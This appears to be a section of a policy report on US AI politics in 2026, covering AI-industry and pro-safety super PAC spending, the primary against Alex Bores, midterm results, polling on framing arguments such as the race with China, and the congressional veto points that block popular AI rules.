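The network's fundraising claims are much higher than the sums in official filings. In April 2026 it announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the main committee's filing for 2025 showed $50.3 million. Adding the $25 million that Axios reports for the first quarter of 2026 gives about $75 million, in line with Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*, which put the total at more than $75 million in June. The $140 million probably included pledges, at least one of which a donor later withdrew.

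Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, both former members of Congress, founded Public First to oppose Leading the Future a few months after it launched. Public First's priorities include more public information about AI companies, export controls on AI chips, and no federal override of state laws without a strong federal standard (*Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight*, Axios, 2026). It has a super PAC for each party and a nonprofit, Public First Action, which said on 30 June that it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days (*AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, Axios).

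Anthropic had given $20 million of that and added another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) says the nonprofit may not use either gift to influence any candidate's election. The restriction keeps Anthropic's money out of campaigns, but the group can use that money for policy work and spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also personally gave $1 million to Public First's network, according to Sledge.

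Smaller super PACs also formed. Gold (2025) reports in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that Meta set up its own, partly to counter state AI rules. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports stricter rules, launched in June 2026.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a Democratic member of New York's state assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law. In November 2025, while he was running for an open House seat in Manhattan, Leading the Future named him as its first target and promised to oppose other politicians who took the same position. The district votes heavily Democratic, so the real contest was the party's primary on 23 June 2026.

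All estimates put Leading the Future's spending against Bores at about $8 million, but estimates of the spending for him vary more. Politico reported just after the primary that super PACs favouring stricter AI rules had spent more than $18 million on his behalf, including about $12 million from Public First. Rogelberg puts the total at $19 million. A Bloomberg story on NDTV Profit, written after the November election, puts Public First's share at $15 million.

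Bores lost to another assembly member, Micah Lasher. With most votes counted, Lasher had 39 percent and Bores 35, according to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026). The two sides were closer in total spending than in AI money. Former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to help Lasher, which together with Leading the Future's $8 million roughly matched the spending for Bores.

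It is hard to credit Leading the Future with the result. Lasher had the support of Governor Kathy Hochul and the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and Rogelberg writes that he was expected to win. Israel was also a major issue in the race. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored California's frontier AI bills, argues that the attack helped Bores. He told Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores was polling in single digits before it. Weigel also wrote in November 2025 that Bores was far from the lead. But the attack brought both publicity and millions of dollars in support, and their separate effects cannot be determined from the vote.

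The network gained little on policy from Lasher's win. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and, unlike Bores, supports a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech he told both "big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from them on children, jobs or the environment. Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, wrote that it was not "crazy to argue" that Leading the Future should have supported Bores instead.

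Leading the Future's election-night statement did not celebrate Bores's loss or name him, and it included the phrase "strong and smart guardrails". A person familiar with its strategy told Politico that the group was unlikely to attack anyone else on that scale. Carson called the loss "a tactical defeat" for Public First but a "strategic victory" for AI safety, because it had shown how much money the cause could raise. Kovacevich replied that people only need to spin a result when they have not succeeded.

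### Brockman's withdrawn gift

Leading the Future had said the Brockmans would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. They did not make the second gift. On 1 June OpenAI said publicly that no outside political group represented its views and that Brockman's support for the super PAC was personal. Ten days later Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" about the distraction and had no plans to give more, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

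The public learned of this only on 30 September, when *The New York Times* reported it. NDTV Profit places the reversal after the Bores race, but the message came about 12 days before the primary, so Bores's defeat cannot have caused the reversal. The campaign against him, by then seven months old, may have contributed. OpenAI employees had criticised the gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation, and *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) attributes the reversal to their pressure. In July a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for Guardrails Alliance.

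In October, Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, distanced himself from it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Public concern about AI can thus affect campaign money without first affecting an election. AI companies compete for a small pool of researchers and engineers, so their executives may find angry employees harder to ignore than a poll. But this pressure depends on how employees feel, and it did not sway Andreessen Horowitz.

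### The general election

Sledge analysed federal election records in the last week of October and found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores alone, but only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Carson had said Public First would spend in 50 to 60 races, but it supported 17 candidates for Congress. Stan, citing WIRED, reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent.

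Sledge plausibly attributes the retreat to the public's dislike of AI, but the networks also had reason to prefer primaries, where fewer people vote and many candidates are unknown. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Leading the Future considered primary spending more effective for making candidates known and shaping their approach to AI policy.

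The network's largest general-election spending was in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million to help Senator Darline Graham, a Republican. Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024, but Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". American Mission also spent more than $500,000 each on Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, and both lost.

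Two sponsors of state AI laws won House seats with Public First's help. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won in San Francisco. Manny Rutinel, who co-sponsored Colorado's 2024 AI law, won in Colorado after making his AI record central to his campaign.

Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million opposing Representative Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat who lost to Angela Gonzalez-Torres.

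The table uses figures NDTV Profit published in the week of the election, when two of Leading the Future's races still had no declared winner.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million (the group's own figure) |
| Candidates for Congress supported | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 | 10 |
| Share elected | 85 percent | 59 percent |

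Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, counted $79 million from all AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats, well below the $117 million total of the table's two figures. That count probably leaves out spending on state races and other kinds of advertising. By any of these counts, the networks spent less on the 2026 elections than Fairshake, which spent $166 million, and Elon Musk, who spent more than $445 million.

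Democrats won both chambers of Congress. At the start of December, their margins were at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Democrats also took six governorships from Republicans, giving them 30 and their first majority of governors since 2011.

### What the results can show

Leading the Future's 85 percent win rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it chose many candidates who were going to win anyway. If 40 of its 48 candidates had a 97 percent chance of winning without its help and the other eight had an even chance, about 43 would have won without it, two more than the 41 NDTV Profit counted. Public First's lower rate may partly reflect harder races, where money is more likely to make a difference. With only 17 candidates, one result changes its rate by about six points.

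The losses are just as hard to interpret. Graham lost on a night when Republicans lost across the country, so his defeat may not have been a verdict on AI money. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Democrats won nearly all the statewide races in Texas, where Musk spent about $224 million. Most Republicans whom either AI network had supported in the closest races also lost, which fits a national swing better than a judgement on AI policy. A fairer test would compare these candidates with similar Republicans who received no AI money.

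Both networks nevertheless claimed success. Carson called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" and said Graham's loss showed that supporting data centres "can't help you". The second claim is better supported, since voters approved local limits on data centres in almost every place that held a vote. Leading the Future backed 41 winning candidates and says it will keep spending in 2028.

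Some of the winners the group backed may not do what it wants. It spent more than $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's governorship, and Donalds then endorsed state AI regulations that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its top beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails" after winning.

Deterrence is harder to assess than wins and losses, because a legislator who drops a bill out of fear rarely says so. The public record shows little sign of deterrence. Hochul signed the RAISE Act a month after the network named the bill's author as a target. She insisted on weaker terms, but California's law offers another explanation for those besides the super PAC. Illinois legislators passed an audit requirement in May 2026. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act a month after Bores lost, and in November more than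 two dozen House members joined a new AI safety caucus. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, a nonpartisan watchdog, disagrees. He told Scripps News in September that the spending was "absolutely working" and would pay off in the new Congress (*AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, 2026), a prediction that can't be checked until its members vote.

Spending on safe seats makes more sense as a way to gain access than as a way to frighten people. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, said after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". Democrats will have 56, so a strict bill will need Republican support, and a donor who wants to weaken it needs only a few allies among the senators whose votes the bill lacks. But a bill to override state AI laws would also need 60 votes, and blocking federal legislation would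 leave in force the state laws that the network was founded to replace.

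## How officials and companies frame the choice: China, innovation and conflicting state laws

Opponents of strict AI rules argue that the rules would deprive the country of something else, such as its lead over China, useful products or a single national market. They seldom argue that safety is unimportant. Political scientists call this framing, which means presenting a choice so that some considerations count more than others. In a 1997 experiment, Thomas Nelson, Rosalee Clawson and Zoe Oxley showed students television news about a Ku Klux Klan rally. Students who saw a report about free speech were more tolerant of the rally than those who saw one about public order.

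Framing AI policy as a competition with China could persuade some voters to stop wanting rules. It could also leave their views unchanged but widen the gap between public opinion and policy by giving officials a reason to discount those views. A legislator who believes that voters care most about beating China will not expect to lose votes by opposing a safety bill. Support for rules should fall when people hear the argument if it persuades them, but hold up if it influences only officials, who would act as though support had fallen.

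### The race with China

President Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have argued that regulation could make the United States lose its technological lead, as Swartz notes in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that technology firms advising the government on AI often described a contest between a democratic order led by the United States and an authoritarian one led by China. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America describes an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

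The argument that regulation could help China overtake the United States deserves serious consideration. Powerful AI has military and intelligence uses, and the first state to develop it might keep its advantage for years. American law does not bind Chinese companies, so a rule that slows American ones could let China develop it first without making the technology any safer. That could also weaken the United States in later negotiations, because China would have little reason to accept American proposals for limits. Someone who fears a catastrophe from AI might therefore still want American companies to stay ahead.

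But competition with China is a much better argument against a long pause than against the laws that states have passed. A company that spends billions of dollars on computing loses little time by publishing a safety plan or hiring an auditor. China also restricts its own developers. Since 2023 it has required companies to register many generative AI services and assess their security before offering them to the public. Those rules serve censorship as well as safety, but companies still have to comply with them. Transformer adds that describing AI development as a race may misrepresent China's priorities, and that it undermines international cooperation.

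Fear of China can also increase support for regulation. In a 2024 survey of 1,040 American voters reported by TIME, 63 percent of all respondents and 73 percent of Republicans thought it should be illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China. Limits on chip exports, which House leaders of both parties supported in November 2026, also restrict American companies because of fear of China.

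### Lost innovation

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended against regulating AI because regulation would impede American dominance, according to the Program for Public Consultation. The California Chamber of Commerce had made a more local version of this argument against SB 1047. Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist who helped fund the super PAC Leading the Future, calls developing AI "a moral obligation". Toscano and Stone (2026) tested the passage containing that phrase on voters in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*.

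The best case for this frame is that people notice the harm a product does but not the harm caused by its absence. A patient who dies because a diagnostic tool arrived two years late does not appear in a list of AI incidents. Compliance also takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue than of a large firm's. And legislators who write detailed rules for a new technology may guard against the wrong danger.

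Europe's general privacy law, the GDPR, offers some evidence for the argument. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect, and that launches of new apps fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have been bad for privacy, but the study suggests that a broad law can sharply reduce the number of new products.

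The GDPR is a better guide to Colorado's 2024 AI act than to the frontier laws. Colorado's act would have applied to many ordinary employers and lenders, whereas California's SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on the largest developers. SB 53 has been in force only since January 2026, too short a time to measure its effect on new products.

### Conflicting state laws

Trade groups and federal officials warn that companies will face a "patchwork" of 50 state rulebooks. Conflicting requirements would burden small firms most, but the main state laws on frontier AI apply mostly to large firms and are very similar to one another.

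The FTC used the word "patchwork" when it proposed its policy statement on preemption, then gave Colorado's act as its example. It objected that the act appeared to force companies to change their models' output to suit the state's "ideological objectives". That objection is to the content of one law, and it would apply even if no other state had an AI law.

This frame is easier for voters to accept than the other two, because people who want strict rules can also agree that there should be one set of them. Supporters of preemption can therefore use the popular idea of national leadership to argue for a bill that might leave people with weaker protection.

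Voters seem less willing to give up state AI rules when a poll question mentions those rules. Toscano and Stone report that 62 percent of voters nationally thought states should be free to regulate AI in businesses and homes. Their employer, the Institute for Family Studies, campaigns against preemption, and the appealing phrase "free to regulate" may have raised support. Still, the result fits Common Sense Media's finding that most people want both the federal government and the states to regulate AI.

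### Do the arguments change voters' minds?

Most Americans consider U.S. leadership in AI at least somewhat important. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 percent of 2,000 adults surveyed in spring 2025 rated its importance at least 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. RAND concluded that the public's view broadly aligned with the White House's. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found less enthusiasm among 3,488 adults in June 2026. Forty-three percent called American leadership extremely or very important, 34 percent somewhat important, and 22 percent not too important or not at all important. Much of the difference comes from RAND counting a 6 as support, since the first two groups in the Pew survey add up to 77 percent.

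Neither survey asked people what they would give up to stay ahead, but the AP-NORC poll of September 2026 came closer by asking about several government priorities. AP reports that about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said this about protecting workers. About half gave that rating to promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. Because people could rate everything highly, a lower rating probably reflects a lower priority.

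Voters also mostly choose safety when a question sets it against competition with China. Swartz, of the polling firm Change Research, reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. More Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, though they favoured it less than Democrats did. Swartz does not give exact percentages. A survey for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative groups that wants AI companies to respect copyright, had a similar result. More people supported AI safeguards than considered it important for America to lead China in technology, according to *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026).

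#### Arguments people accept without changing sides

The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which contains the full questionnaire for its consultation survey, gives the clearest picture of how people respond to the innovation argument. Respondents read five arguments for government tests of AI that makes critical decisions and five against, alternating between the two sides, before saying whether they favoured the tests. The table shows the percentage who found each opposing argument very or somewhat convincing.

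| Argument against the tests | All | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution would slow development and hurt innovation | 60 | 65 | 57 |
| Industry can set safety standards faster than government | 64 | 69 | 60 |
| Existing law already makes companies liable for harm | 62 | 66 | 60 |
| Companies that harm customers will lose them | 59 | 66 | 54 |
| Federal officials would build their own bias into the tests | 69 | 73 | 69 |

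After reading the arguments for and against the tests, 79 percent of the sample favoured them. Since 60 percent had found the innovation argument convincing, at least 39 percent must have accepted it and still favoured the tests. The arguments in favour convinced more people, between 77 and 84 percent. PPC did not ask about the tests before people read the arguments, so its figures cannot show how much the opposing arguments reduced support.

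Arguments based on distrust of federal officials were more persuasive than arguments about innovation, including among Democrats. Opponents of AI rules might therefore do better by attacking the regulator than by promising new products. Focus groups by the research firm Engagious had similar results. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes July and August sessions in which conservatives grudgingly accepted regulation but responded better to specific measures than to "more regulation" in general.

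Toscano and Stone tested statements from prominent people on voters without naming the speakers. Thirty-five percent agreed with David Sacks's statement that the government should help American companies win by removing red tape, and 21 percent disagreed. Andreessen's statement divided voters almost evenly, 32 to 31. Forty-four percent agreed with Republican senator Josh Hawley's claim that AI works against "the working man", and 60 percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV's call for AI developers to "cultivate moral discernment". The Pope's lead is unsurprising because his statement is so mild, but Hawley's is as sharp as Sacks's. The comparison suggests that the case for speed is not especially persuasive even when voters don't know that an unpopular person is making it.

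#### Randomised experiments

Measuring a message's effect requires showing it to a random part of the sample and comparing their answers with everyone else's. The closest such experiment on China is old and concerned military spending. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. Some read that the United States had to stay ahead of China, while others read about the dangers of an arms race or the two countries' common humanity. Most of the messages hardly changed views on investing in military AI or cooperating with China. Only the warning about an arms race had a clear effect, reducing agreement that the United States should invest more by 27 percent, according to the report.

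A more recent conjoint experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg concerns regulation directly. Respondents' 12-point preference for safety over innovation was much the same for AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, and it did not vary with left-right ideology. However, the proposals did not mention China, and a label such as "innovation" is weaker than a full argument about lost medicines or jobs.

The largest shift towards speed was 14 points, in the America's New Majority Project poll. That poll compared answers before and after without a control group, so some people may have given the answer they thought the pollster wanted.

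None of these studies randomly assigned Americans to hear the China argument and then asked about a particular AI rule, so the argument's exact effect is unknown. The evidence suggests that it persuades a minority and leaves most people in favour of safeguards. Even a small effect could matter for a bill on frontier AI with about 60 percent support, but it would not explain why measures with nearly 80 percent support fail.

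### What officials think voters want

Politicians often misjudge public opinion. For *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), David Broockman and Christopher Skovron surveyed 3,765 state legislative politicians in 2012 and 2014 about opinion in their districts on nine issues, then compared the answers with estimates from national polls. Politicians in both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies, Republicans most of all. One likely reason is that Republican citizens were especially likely to contact legislators in those years, so the people legislators heard from were unrepresentative.

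Congressional staff make similar mistakes. In *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019), Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes surveyed about 100 senior aides on issues including gun background checks and the minimum wage. Aides misjudged what their constituents wanted, and those who relied more on conservative and business groups for information had a more skewed view. The sample was small, and aides who already agree with business groups may seek them out, so the link does not prove that lobbyists misled anyone.

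Neither study covered AI, but if the same errors apply, legislators, particularly Republicans, probably underestimate support for AI rules. They hear regularly from technology firms that describe voters as worried about China, and rarely from the much larger number of people who favour tests and audits. Lobbying and framing would then reinforce each other without changing voters' opinions.

Correcting officials' misperceptions of public opinion might help, but the evidence is mixed. In *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson (2011) gave a random half of the New Mexico House polling from their districts on a state budget proposal. Those legislators were much more likely to vote with their constituents than those who did not receive it. Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter later offered 2,346 legislators an online summary of district opinion.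 Only 11 percent opened it, and their perceptions did not become more accurate. Officials seem able to use polling on an upcoming vote when they are given it, but few seek it out.

Inaction can also have causes other than legislators' ignorance of public opinion. More accurate polling would do little to change the vote of a legislator who already knows that constituents support an AI bill but expects few of them to base their votes on it.

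### How an AI bill becomes partisan

State legislators' views were once close to those of the public. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021. Only about 2 percent responded (129 legislative offices in 44 states), and Republicans were somewhat overrepresented. Sixty-five percent of respondents said it was better to start regulating AI then than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Asked to choose, 73 percent, including 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans, said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern that innovators should take more seriously, rather than that its benefits were tremendous and its risks manageable.

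Republican legislators shared Democrats' concern about AI's risks but disagreed with them about what to do. Sixty-seven percent of Democrats favoured formal government regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans, most of whom preferred lighter oversight. Republicans also ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did among the groups worth listening to on AI, so they would have been more receptive to a company's warning about innovation.

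Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can turn a new issue partisan: how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who speaks for each side, and which older political fight the issue becomes part of. They traced these through four state laws.

- **Idaho, 2019.** A bill on software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial originally required proof that the software was free of bias. Opponents disputed that bias was a real problem. The sponsor, a Republican, shifted his argument to the secrecy of the software, and the bill passed unanimously after legislators removed the bias requirement.
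- **Illinois, 2019 and 2021.** Employers had to tell applicants when AI analysed their video interviews, a duty that both parties supported. Two years later some Republicans opposed an amendment requiring certain employers to report applicants' race.
- **Colorado, 2021.** A bill on discrimination by insurers' algorithms set insurance associations and chambers of commerce against civil rights and consumer groups. It passed on a party-line vote.
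- **Colorado, 2022.** Six academics testified for a bill restricting facial recognition by police and schools, and more Republicans supported it than had supported the insurance bill.

The study covers only bills that became law, and the survey predates ChatGPT, so it is no guide to how partisan AI is now. Its pattern does fit a Republican governor's later veto of Virginia's discrimination bill. The cases suggest that advocates can keep Republican support by proposing transparency about a new danger, though they may have to give up the stronger duties they wanted.

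Voters have begun to receive partisan cues too. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Republicans and Democrats rated AI companies about equally in the 2024 Axios Harris survey of corporate reputations. Two years later, Republicans had become more favourable and Democrats had almost no favourable view. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge as a Key Issue Concerning Voters* (2026), published on security researcher Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, attributes part of the alignment to Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. Despite this split over AI companies, most Republicans still support rules when a pollster describes them.

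### Company leaders ask for a slower pace

In 2026 some of the people who might have been expected to warn about losing the AI race began to warn about moving too fast. In July, AI company employees called for a slower pace in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, coordinate with one another on the pace of development, and seek cooperation between countries.

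ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Altman and Musk went further than their companies' usual support for federal standards by accepting that speed itself was a problem.

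Critics can reasonably doubt the companies' motives. Leading companies have less to lose from a coordinated slowdown than rivals trying to catch up, and an agreement among competitors about pace could also reduce competition. A self-interested slowdown can still reduce risk. The larger limitation is that a company can send away the outside evaluators it invites unless a law requires their presence.

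Trump refused to slow down, which the Associated Press attributes to concern that China would gain an advantage. It reported on 29 September that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI. He was still using the China argument after leaders of the companies expected to win the race had asked for a slower one, though they and their investors had helped to spread that argument. Amodei's third step, an agreement between countries, answered it because the agreement would slow China as well.

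Voters who worry about China seem open to an international agreement. Engagious found that some conservative men feared nothing would bind China if the United States regulated itself, and that most of these men supported a binding international agreement. In *National Tracking Poll #2605066* (2026), a survey of 750 Republican voters for ARI, which advocates AI safeguards, 77 percent supported Trump negotiating an agreement with China. Eighty-one percent would let the government delay the release of an AI system that national security experts considered a serious cyber or biological threat. The question about delays assumes that the experts are right about the threat, which makes a delay easier to support.

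### What a divided elite changes

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller argued that people form their political opinions mostly from the messages that reach them. Attentive citizens tend to adopt leaders' views when the leaders agree, but follow their own party when leaders divide along party lines, so opinion polarises. This implies that disagreement among elites gives the public more room to form its own views only if each party contains people on both sides.

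AI still partly meets that condition. Republicans such as Hawley and Utah's Doug Fiefia want stronger rules, while Trump and Cruz resist them. Industry leaders are also split. Neither party has a clear advantage. According to AP, only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans think their own party is better equipped to handle AI, and 67 percent of adults disapprove of Trump's handling of it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center said of its own survey that "the public is waiting to see what politicians will do" and that either party could benefit.

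The executives' change of message does not seem to have changed public opinion much, since about as many people said in late September as in February that AI was developing too fast. In the first round of focus groups, Engagious used warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei to argue that AI could cause a catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, the researchers replaced these warnings with an account of the attack on Hugging Face, which most participants had not heard of, and both groups took the danger much more seriously.

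These sessions were small, qualitative and designed to find an effective case for safeguards, so they cannot show how many voters would respond the same way. They suggest that documented incidents persuade sceptics better than executives' predictions, perhaps because conservatives distrust the executives or because predictions are easier to dismiss.

The split among leaders probably matters more to legislators. A Republican who supports mandatory evaluation can now cite the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, and a colleague who says any slowdown would help China has to explain why those executives disagree. This does not directly give voters more influence, but it removes an excuse for ignoring them. It helps most with measures the companies have accepted, such as outside evaluators. Legislators who want limits the companies have not accepted must still argue against both the companies and a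 president whose position on China many Republican voters share.

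## Institutions that make blocking easier than passing, in the United States and abroad

American government is slow to act on most subjects, so the gap on AI may not have a cause specific to AI. Opponents can stop a bill by winning at any one of a series of veto points, stages at which one person or body can block it. In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis argued that policy becomes harder to change as more actors have to agree and as their preferences move further apart. If veto points are the main cause of the gap, popular measures on other subjects should also fail in Congress, and countries with fewer veto points should find it easier to pass popular AI rules.

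### A bill's route through Congress

Suppose a bill has to pass five stages, with an 80 percent chance at each. Its overall chance is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. If opponents cut the chance at one stage to 40 percent, the overall chance falls to 16 percent. Supporters who made one stage certain would raise the overall chance from 33 percent to only 41 percent. The stages aren't independent, because a party that controls one often controls the next, so a popular bill may do better.

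A new bill in Congress goes to one or more committees, and most bills get no further. Each committee's chair decides which bills receive a hearing and a vote. In the House, 218 members can force a bill to the floor by signing a discharge petition, but majority-party members who sign have to defy their own leaders.

Party leaders decide which of the remaining bills get a floor vote. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders in September 2026 to schedule their AI bill. A bipartisan antitrust bill aimed at large technology platforms did not get a Senate floor vote in 2022, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid*.

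The House and Senate must pass identical text. In the Senate, opponents can filibuster a bill by refusing to end debate, and stopping them takes 60 of the 100 senators, so 41 senators can block most bills. Because every state has two senators whatever its population, those 41 could in theory represent only about 11 percent of Americans, though the smallest states rarely vote as a bloc.

A president or governor can veto a bill. Congress has overridden only about 7 percent of regular presidential vetoes. Governors have stopped AI or data-centre bills in California, Virginia and Maine.

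Courts can suspend or strike down a law, but they cannot enact one that legislators failed to pass. In 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws restricting election deepfakes, one of them on free-speech grounds. More than 80 percent of Americans support banning deepfakes from campaign advertisements, but constitutional rights are meant partly to limit what a majority can do.

A failure at any stage before the courts leaves existing law in place, which for frontier AI means almost no federal rules.

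### Background checks for gun buyers

Background checks on gun buyers are a useful comparison because they were about as popular as any AI rule and far more salient than most. In December 2012, a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Senators Joe Manchin, a West Virginia Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Pennsylvania Republican, responded by proposing to extend the checks to gun shows and online sales. Polls put support for wider checks near 90 percent. President Barack Obama campaigned for the proposal, and parents of the murdered children lobbied senators in person.

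On 17 April 2013 the Senate voted 54 to 46 for the Manchin-Toomey amendment, which would have expanded background checks on gun buyers, but it needed 60 votes. The majority leader, Harry Reid, supported the amendment but voted against it so that he could bring it up again later.

The 60-vote rule stopped a measure that most senators wanted and that had drawn intense public attention, so attention alone is not enough to get a popular measure through Congress. But the filibuster may not have been the only obstacle, since Republicans controlled the House and might never have scheduled a vote. Gun owners who opposed new rules were also unusually committed, and were more likely than supporters of the rules to contact officials and to vote on the issue.

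Support for the bill was also weaker than support for the idea. In a Gallup poll after the Senate's vote, 65 percent said the measure should have passed and 29 percent agreed with its defeat. In 2016, Nevada voters approved background checks for most private gun sales by less than one point, and Maine voters rejected them by 52 to 48. The state measures differed from the Senate's, and the campaigns gave opponents a chance to make their case, but the gap between 90 percent support in a poll and a nearly even vote is large. Support may drop similarly for AI bills. SB 1047 had about 60 percent support in California, while general questions about safety tests got nearly 80 percent.

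In one respect, AI rules have better prospects than gun control, because their opponents have money but no equivalent to the millions of gun owners who may vote against a senator over gun policy alone. On data centres, the voters who care most want more restrictions.

Congress eventually acted on guns in June 2022, after mass shootings in Buffalo and in Uvalde, Texas. Fifteen Republican senators helped to pass a law that tightened checks on buyers under 21 and paid for state programmes, but did not extend checks to all private sales. If AI follows the same course, a federal law may arrive years after the public first asked for one and cover much less than people wanted.

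### The Congress that sits from January 2027

Democrats will control both chambers from January, but President Trump can veto bills until January 2029. With 56 senators, Democrats need four Republicans to end a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 House members if everyone voted, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. A Senate majority could abolish the filibuster for ordinary bills, but that would do little to get AI rules enacted as long as Trump was ready to veto them.

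It is uncertain whether Trump would veto them all. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* quotes a post in which he declared himself "100% in favor of Super Intelligence". But he signed the Take It Down Act and has asked companies for voluntary audits. McQue's *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (2026) reports that Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who votes with the Democrats, thinks Trump may be persuadable because "he changes his mind every day".

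Some Republican senators may be willing to negotiate. Ted Cruz, who led the push for the 2025 moratorium on state laws, said he hoped the parties could agree on "addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. However, Republicans face less pressure from their own voters. MeriTalk reports that in the NBC exit poll, 65 percent of Democrats and 39 percent of Republicans called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

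Democrats also have to agree with one another. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports that the party plans many bills on AI systems and data centres. Sanders wants to ban the development of superintelligent AI, and Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wants a pause on advanced AI. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington has proposed safety standards, continuous testing and reports of serious failures, while three other Democratic senators back a permanent AI safety board in the Commerce Department. In June the three co-chairs of the House Democrats' Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy refused to support the bipartisan Obernolte-Trahan draft. They wrote in *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". A stricter bill may unite more Democrats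 but still fail to win the Republican votes it needs.

#### The dispute over a select panel

Several committees can claim jurisdiction over AI. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries made the senior Democrats on the Science and the Energy and Commerce committees ex officio co-chairs of the party's AI commission when he created it, according to the Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren's *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission* (2025). Lofgren is now in line to chair the Science committee, and FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* lists AI among her three legislative priorities.

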